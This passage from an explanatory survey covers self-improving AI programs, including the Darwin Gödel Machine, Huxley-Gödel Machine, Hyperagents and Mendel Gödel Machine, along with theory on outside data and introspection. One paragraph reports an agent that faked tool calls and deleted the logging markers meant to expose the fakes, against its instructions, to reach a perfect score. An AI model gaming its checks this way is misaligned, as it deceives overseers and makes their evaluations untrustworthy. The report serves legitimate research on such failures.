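Chen's examples of reservoirs include real data, teacher models, web searches and human feedback, but also uniform noise. Noise can keep a model's outputs varied and may help a learner explore, but it contains no information about X. In Chen's test, for example, a small language model trained on random samples of its own text kept some variety but became much worse at predicting real text. Mixing in 10% real data limited both the loss of variety and the decline in prediction.

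The share of outside data can fall towards zero and still bring the error towards zero, if it falls slowly enough. In a model by Zenil and his co-authors, each generation mixes a fraction α of a true distribution with 1 − α of its predecessor's. If α is 1/2, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps shrinking. If α is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error approaches zero only if the fractions add up to infinity, as they do in the first case. This calculation assumes no sampling error.

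Li and colleagues also accept as outside signals a program that tests answers, a fixed set of criteria or a frozen judge, as long as the signal doesn't drift along with the model. Random errors in a stable signal tend to cancel out, but a consistent bias accumulates.

But a judge can be stable without adding information. A frozen copy of the original model, Z₀, may restore something that later models have lost, but the judge and the later models all derive from Z₀, so together they can't contain more information about X than Z₀ did. A frozen judge can add more only if it was trained on other data.

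Zenil and his co-authors also treat the rules of chess as external when a program trains by playing against itself. They draw the boundary around the learning model, so the rules are outside it even if they are stored on the same computer. The rules determine who wins regardless of what the model currently predicts, just as a proof checker determines whether a proof is valid. If the boundary encloses the whole computer, and the rules were there from the start, the system is closed but can still improve at chess, as the endgame program did. A measurement of a new chemical is different because no boundary around the computer would include the result in advance.

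### Why a reward cannot replace access to the code

A system that receives a reward still has to change something in response. In their 2026 paper on self-referential introspection, Zhang and colleagues distinguish choosing between changes from making them. If version A earns a reward of 3 and version B earns 5, the system has a reason to keep B. But it can't learn from those rewards what B's code contains, and without access to its code, it can't edit a particular line.

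Zhang and colleagues' theorem concerns a finite system that can compute any chosen edit to its own code, leave the rest unchanged and keep this ability afterwards. The system may receive rewards from outside, but not a copy of its code. They argue that it must contain a description of itself and a part that expands the description into the full program. Their proof considers an edit that changes nothing. To make this edit, the system must produce a successor identical to itself, so it must be able to write out its whole code.

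This argument assumes that the system builds each successor as a complete new text. A program that instead overwrites one address in its own memory leaves the others unchanged without describing them. The theorem also doesn't cover blind changes. If random mutations alter a program and an outside judge keeps the better versions, the program can improve without any access to its code, as organisms do in evolution. Zhang and colleagues accept that blind changes might eventually produce good programs, but they don't count this as self-directed improvement.

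From this they conjecture that a system can keep modifying itself recursively only if its first self-improving program can simulate its own code. They call this the "introspection threshold" and find no evidence that current language models have crossed it.

An outside judge helps with what Zhang and colleagues call the "foresight barrier", their version of the earlier result that no program can recognise improvements in every case. A judge that waits to see what the successor achieves doesn't have to predict it. But the system then continues to depend on the judge, according to Zhang and colleagues.

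However, a judge that is a program faces the same barrier. It can test a successor for a limited time, but the system could run that test itself. An outside judge has an advantage if it reports something the system can't compute, such as whether a new bridge design survived a storm.

### What outside help can change

*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* examines which tasks a system can solve only with outside help. "Bounded" here refers to the yes-or-no questions that a system can always answer correctly, with no limit on time or memory. Let A be the resources the system has from the start, and C(A) the class of all tasks that some program can decide with them. A system may rewrite its solver, its tests and its method of improvement any number of times. If a program using A can carry out the whole process, every task the system learns to decide is in C(A), because one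 fixed program can simulate all the rewrites.

If the system also receives help from a resource E, the class grows at most to the tasks that some program can decide using A and E together. If a program using A could compute E's answers, the class doesn't grow at all. A language model running on an ordinary computer with fixed settings is such a resource, so it may save the system years of work, but it can't add tasks to the class.

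A finite amount of external input can't enlarge the class of problems a system can decide either. Suppose an oracle supplies a million answers about which programs halt, and the system stores them. Some ordinary program already contains the same answers in a table, and like the system, it still fails on some other programs. To decide the halting problem, the system would need continuing access to the oracle. With that access, even a program that only forwards each question could decide it, so a system can become able to decide more problems without any change to its code.

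A finite external input can still supply a missing fact. Suppose a person privately chooses 0 or 1, the system must name the choice, and everything else it can observe is the same in both cases. No rule can guarantee the right answer, but one truthful message containing that bit is enough for the task.

A learner can find it hard to know when it no longer needs help. The theory was tested on simulated tasks in which a learner had to identify a hidden rule of the kind described earlier. In one set of 600 trials, the learner dismissed its teacher once its predictions stopped changing. In 193 of those trials, it was still wrong on more than 2% of inputs. A learner that started with a list of the right questions always found the exact rule, and needed 12 answers on average. That list was also outside help, and the theory includes a proof that no general procedure can extract such a list from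 every program that defines a family of rules.

None of this limits how fast or how useful a system can become within C(A). It also doesn't show that the help must come from people. A person is necessary only if no other source can supply the missing information, as with the private choice of 0 or 1.

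## How do working self-modifying programs differ from the Gödel machine?

Several programs can now rewrite their own code and improve at a task, but they test their rewrites instead of proving them useful. The best-known ones wrap editable code around a large language model that never changes, and score each new version on a set of problems. "Bounded" here refers to ability as measured by those scores.

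### Before language models

Schmidhuber's *success-story algorithm*, a working method from the 1990s that predates his Gödel machine, lets a learning program change itself freely and later undoes changes that did not increase its average reward. At checkpoints, it calculates the average reward per cycle since each surviving change. These averages must rise from the oldest change to the newest, and the first must exceed the average over the program's whole lifetime. If either condition fails, the algorithm undoes the latest change and checks again.

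For example, suppose a program has earned 100 units of reward in 1,000 cycles. It changed itself at cycle 400, when it had 20 units, and at cycle 800, when it had 80. Its average reward per cycle is 0.1 over its whole life, 0.133 since the first change and 0.1 since the second. The algorithm keeps the first change but undoes the second, because the average since the second is lower than the average since the first. The rule for undoing changes stays fixed, and the rewards come from outside the program. This evidence can be misleading, because rewards may have risen for some other reason.

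In 2012, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber published "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", which examines the technical problems of building the proof-based design. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites that work and says a feasible implementation was elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived. But the agents it lists don't search for proofs. Apparently there is still no full Gödel machine, meaning one that has found a target theorem about its own code and acted on it.

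### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the requirement for proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine* because they think most changes to an AI system cannot, in practice, be proved beneficial. For instance, a new testing tool may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another.

Their system evolves *coding agents*. Each agent is a Python program that passes a programming problem to a language model, runs the commands the model generates and returns the results to it. The first agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing files or overwriting them whole. Agents can rewrite their prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model.

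The system starts with this one agent in an *archive* and repeats four steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, with a preference for agents that score well and have few children.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a problem that the parent failed, along with the hidden tests for that problem. It then proposes one general improvement.
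3. **Edit.** The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. **Test.** The child attempts 10 problems and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest children attempt another 140.

The probability of choosing a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of problems it solves and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half of the problems and has nine such children gets a weight of 0.050. An agent that solves only 20% but has no children gets 0.047, so the system is almost as likely to choose it.

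A child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system can accept worse children because the parent stays in the archive, so a bad rewrite wastes only the time and money spent testing it. A Gödel machine overwrites the program it is running and may be unable to restore the old version. In the main run, about half of the children could still edit code, and the best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents.

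### What the rewriting contributed

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot, which consists of exercises in six programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with one part of the design removed or changed.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
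| First agent, before any rewriting | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Only the latest agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The best agents improved through ordinary software engineering. One change replaced the tool that overwrote whole files with a tool that could edit a single passage. Another had the agent make several attempts at a problem and use a language model to choose between them. The best agent nearly matched the leading open-source agent designed by people, which solved 51% of the same SWE-bench problems.

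The third row of the table is the most informative about self-modification. In that version, the agents improve but the editor never does, and it still achieves 19 of the 30 points that the full version gains on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents do the editing added the other 11. But the comparison is uneven, because the full run cost about $22,000 and the run with a fixed editor cost about $10,000. Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

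The scores are also noisy. If an agent can solve half of all problems of some kind, its score on a random sample of 60 will typically be off by six or seven points. A search that picks the best of many noisy scores tends to pick a lucky one. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the first agent scored 14.2% and the best one 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5.

The SWE-bench result has no such check, because it comes from the same problems that guided the search. OpenAI's February 2026 audit also found faulty tests in many of the SWE-bench Verified problems it examined. A faulty test can reject a correct solution, so the percentages are a poor measure of absolute skill, though they are more useful for comparing agents that attempted the same problems.

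Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used in the search, the first agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best agent solved 59.5%. The best Polyglot agent improved other models' scores much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, so much of the agent's gain was probably specific to o3-mini, the model it had evolved with.

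In a separate run, one agent cheated to raise its score. The language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result instead of using the tool. Zhang and colleagues had the program log special markers at every real call, so that a marker in the model's own text would reveal a fake. One agent earned the perfect score of 2.0 after two edits by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this, and the model still made up tool calls. Another agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Requiring proof, as a Gödel machine does, would not have prevented the cheating. If the machine's utility function were this score, removing the markers would raise its utility, and the machine might prove that it would.

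### Choosing parents by their descendants

An agent that solves many problems may still be bad at editing itself. In 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and six others presented the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which keeps the archive and the self-edits but chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the name refers to Huxley's notion of a *clade*, an ancestor and all its descendants.

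Suppose two agents have each attempted 10 problems, and each has descendants that have attempted 50 in total:

| Agent | Solved by the agent | Solved by its descendants | Solved by the whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 16 of 60 |
| B | 4 of 10 | 35 of 50 | 39 of 60 |

If both have the same number of children, the Darwin system prefers A, whose own score is higher. The Huxley system prefers B. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the rule. For each agent, the system draws a random number from

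Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures)),

where the counts cover the whole clade and κ controls how much the draws vary. It then edits the agent with the highest number. With κ = 1, the average draw is 0.27 for A and 0.65 for B. A clade with few results has a wide spread of possible draws, so it sometimes wins and gets a chance to prove itself.

The Huxley system also decides at each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one on another problem. It creates a new agent whenever N^α is at least the number of agents in the archive, where N is the number of test results so far and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and 100 results, it creates a new agent if the archive holds at most 10. When it tests an existing agent instead, it chooses which one based on each agent's own results, not its clade's.

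This brings the method a little closer to the Gödel machine, whose target theorem takes into account everything that follows from a rewrite, including later rewrites. The Huxley system estimates something similar from the descendants that exist so far. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a theorem from the Huxley paper, which states that, under certain assumptions, access to the true clade values would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. Because the real system has only estimates of these values, the theorem does not guarantee that any particular rewrite is useful.

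### Making the editor editable

In the Darwin system, an agent edits its own code, but a fixed procedure determines what it should improve. The design also assumes that agents that are better at the test problems will be better at editing themselves. This is plausible for programming problems, because self-editing is a form of programming. But learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at changing its code.

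*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, removed the fixed procedure. A *hyperagent* is a single program containing a *task agent*, which works on the problems, and a *meta agent*, which can edit the whole program, including itself. The meta agent's first instruction is simply to modify any part of the code at a given location. It has access to the earlier agents' code and results, and to the number of rounds remaining.

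In each round, the system chooses a parent from the archive by a rule much like the Darwin system's. The parent's meta agent edits the program to produce a child, which the system tests and adds to the archive if it runs. If an edit improves how the meta agent diagnoses failures, the child can use that improvement for the next edit.

Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times. Besides programming, the tasks were predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised writing rewards for walking forward, but in the final test they had to write one that would make the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on the final tests.

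| Task | First agent | Best hyperagent | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, the Darwin system |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.630, an existing AI reviewer |
| Robot rewards | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.348, a reward for height alone |

A reward for height alone taught the robot to stand tall. The hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump.

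The first agent scored zero in paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, so measuring from that score exaggerates the progress. One later version accepted 99% of the papers and was right 49% of the time, so always giving the same answer would score about half. The improvement in judgement was therefore closer to 20 points than to 70.

Without human changes, the Darwin system had a median score of 0.0 on both new tasks. When people rewrote its diagnosis procedure for these tasks, it reached 0.590 in paper review and 0.348 in robot rewards. The hyperagents did about as well without this help; their medians were higher, but the differences were not statistically significant. They did significantly better than versions with a fixed meta agent, which scored 0.0 and 0.213, and versions without an archive, which scored 0.0 and 0.116.

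The meta agents' inventions included code to record scores across generations and store notes for later versions. According to one note, generation 55 judged papers most accurately but too harshly. Another note described generation 66, which accepted 94% of the papers, as an overcorrection and gave a target between the two.

### Do the gains transfer?

To find out whether the meta agents had learned anything general, Zhang and colleagues tested them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. From the paper-review and robot runs, they chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved on them most, giving less weight to gains that took more generations. They then transferred the task agent, the meta agent, both or neither. In each case, they kept the meta agent fixed while it produced new task agents for 50 rounds.

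| Transferred part | Median gain in grading accuracy | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

This is the best evidence from these experiments that a program has improved its ability to improve. All five transferred meta agents did far better than the original on a task that none of them had seen. But the original task agent again scored zero at the start because its answers were in the wrong format, so an unknown part of the gain came from fixing the format, which the original meta agent mostly failed to do.

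The advantage was smaller in longer runs where the meta agent could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from the transferred ones scored 0.640 and those that started from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred meta agents may therefore save time without improving final performance.

In another run, a transferred meta agent started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grading program. It raised the grader's accuracy on the full set of problems from 56.1% to 60.1%, mainly because the modified grader recognised more solutions that were partly or almost correct.

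The hyperagents still can't change the language model, the problems, the scoring, the number of rounds or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues kept these parts fixed for safety, to prevent cheating and to keep the runs comparable. In a smaller trial, they let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. The average score over paper review and robot rewards was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the hyperagents' own rules and 0.532 with the rule designed by people, though the differences were not significant. In every run, the hyperagents reinvented a standard method that gives a bonus to options tried less often.

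A run of 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards used about 84 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. About 33 million of these went to self-editing and the rest to testing.

### Other systems

Related systems differ mainly in what they let an agent rewrite and when. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running, and Live-SWE-Agent, which builds new tools while it works on a software problem. SICA, a coding agent from 2025, edits its whole codebase and always promotes the best version so far, much like the fourth row of the Darwin table. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) mentions MetaSkill-Evolve, in which a fast loop revises the agent's skills and a slower loop revises how the fast loop makes those revisions.

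The Mendel Gödel Machine, from August 2026, keeps the Huxley system's search but gives agents more evidence before they edit themselves. An agent may see its own attempts at two different problems, or another agent's attempt at a problem it failed. Suppose an agent fails a problem that depends on five parts of its code, one of which is faulty. A random guess at the faulty part has a one in five chance of being right. If a second failure has the same cause and involves only two of those parts, the chance rises to one in two. Liu and colleagues prove in a simplified model that comparisons help in this way if the evidence is sound. Their simulations don't test that condition, because they set the size of the advantage in advance.

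They also report that the system raised the Polyglot score of an open language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same surrounding code reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These results come from a separate team, so they give some independent support to the general method, but they don't replicate the original Darwin or Hyperagents runs.

| System | Can rewrite | Stays fixed | In place of proof | Comes from outside the rewritable code |
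|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success-story algorithm | The learner's behaviour | The rule for undoing changes | Faster reward after a change | Rewards |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's prompts, tools and workflow | Language model, diagnosis procedure, choice of parents, tests | The agent's test scores | The model's answers, problems, hidden tests, scores |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, search rule, tests | The clade's test scores | The model's answers, problems, scores |
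| Hyperagents | The task agent and the meta agent | Language model, choice of parents, tests, number of rounds | The agent's test scores | The model's answers, problems, scores |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Language model, search rule, tests | The clade's test scores | The model's answers, problems, other agents' attempts, scores |

### Are these systems closed?

If the boundary encloses only the code that an agent can rewrite, none of these systems is closed. A language model outside the boundary writes the edits, and outside scores determine which agents are likely to have children. The scores carry little information, at most 60 bits for 60 pass-or-fail results. But the Darwin system's diagnosis model also reads the hidden tests, which can contain much more information about what a correct solution must do. With this boundary, the experiments can't show what a program would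 achieve by itself.

If the boundary also enclosed the language model, the problems, the tests and a stored list of random numbers, everything would be present at the start and the run would be closed. Zhang and colleagues used commercial models over the internet, but an open model on the same computer could replace those models. Such a run would still produce better agents, so these experiments support the claim that a closed system can improve at a task. As with the chess program that works out endgames, this improvement doesn't conflict with the limits on information.

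The closed system would include a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing and code, which helps explain the result. The agents mostly found better ways to use that model, and none of the experiments let an agent retrain it. An agent that retrained its model only on the model's own output would face the problems of self-training without outside data.

The experiments also don't show that improvement can continue indefinitely. Zhang and colleagues report that the hyperagents' progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, perhaps because the problems and the scoring never changed. They state that their results do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. A fixed benchmark also limits how much improvement the search can detect. Polyglot has 225 exercises, so an agent that solves 96.9% of them has about seven left. Once an agent solves those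 too, a better agent can't score higher.
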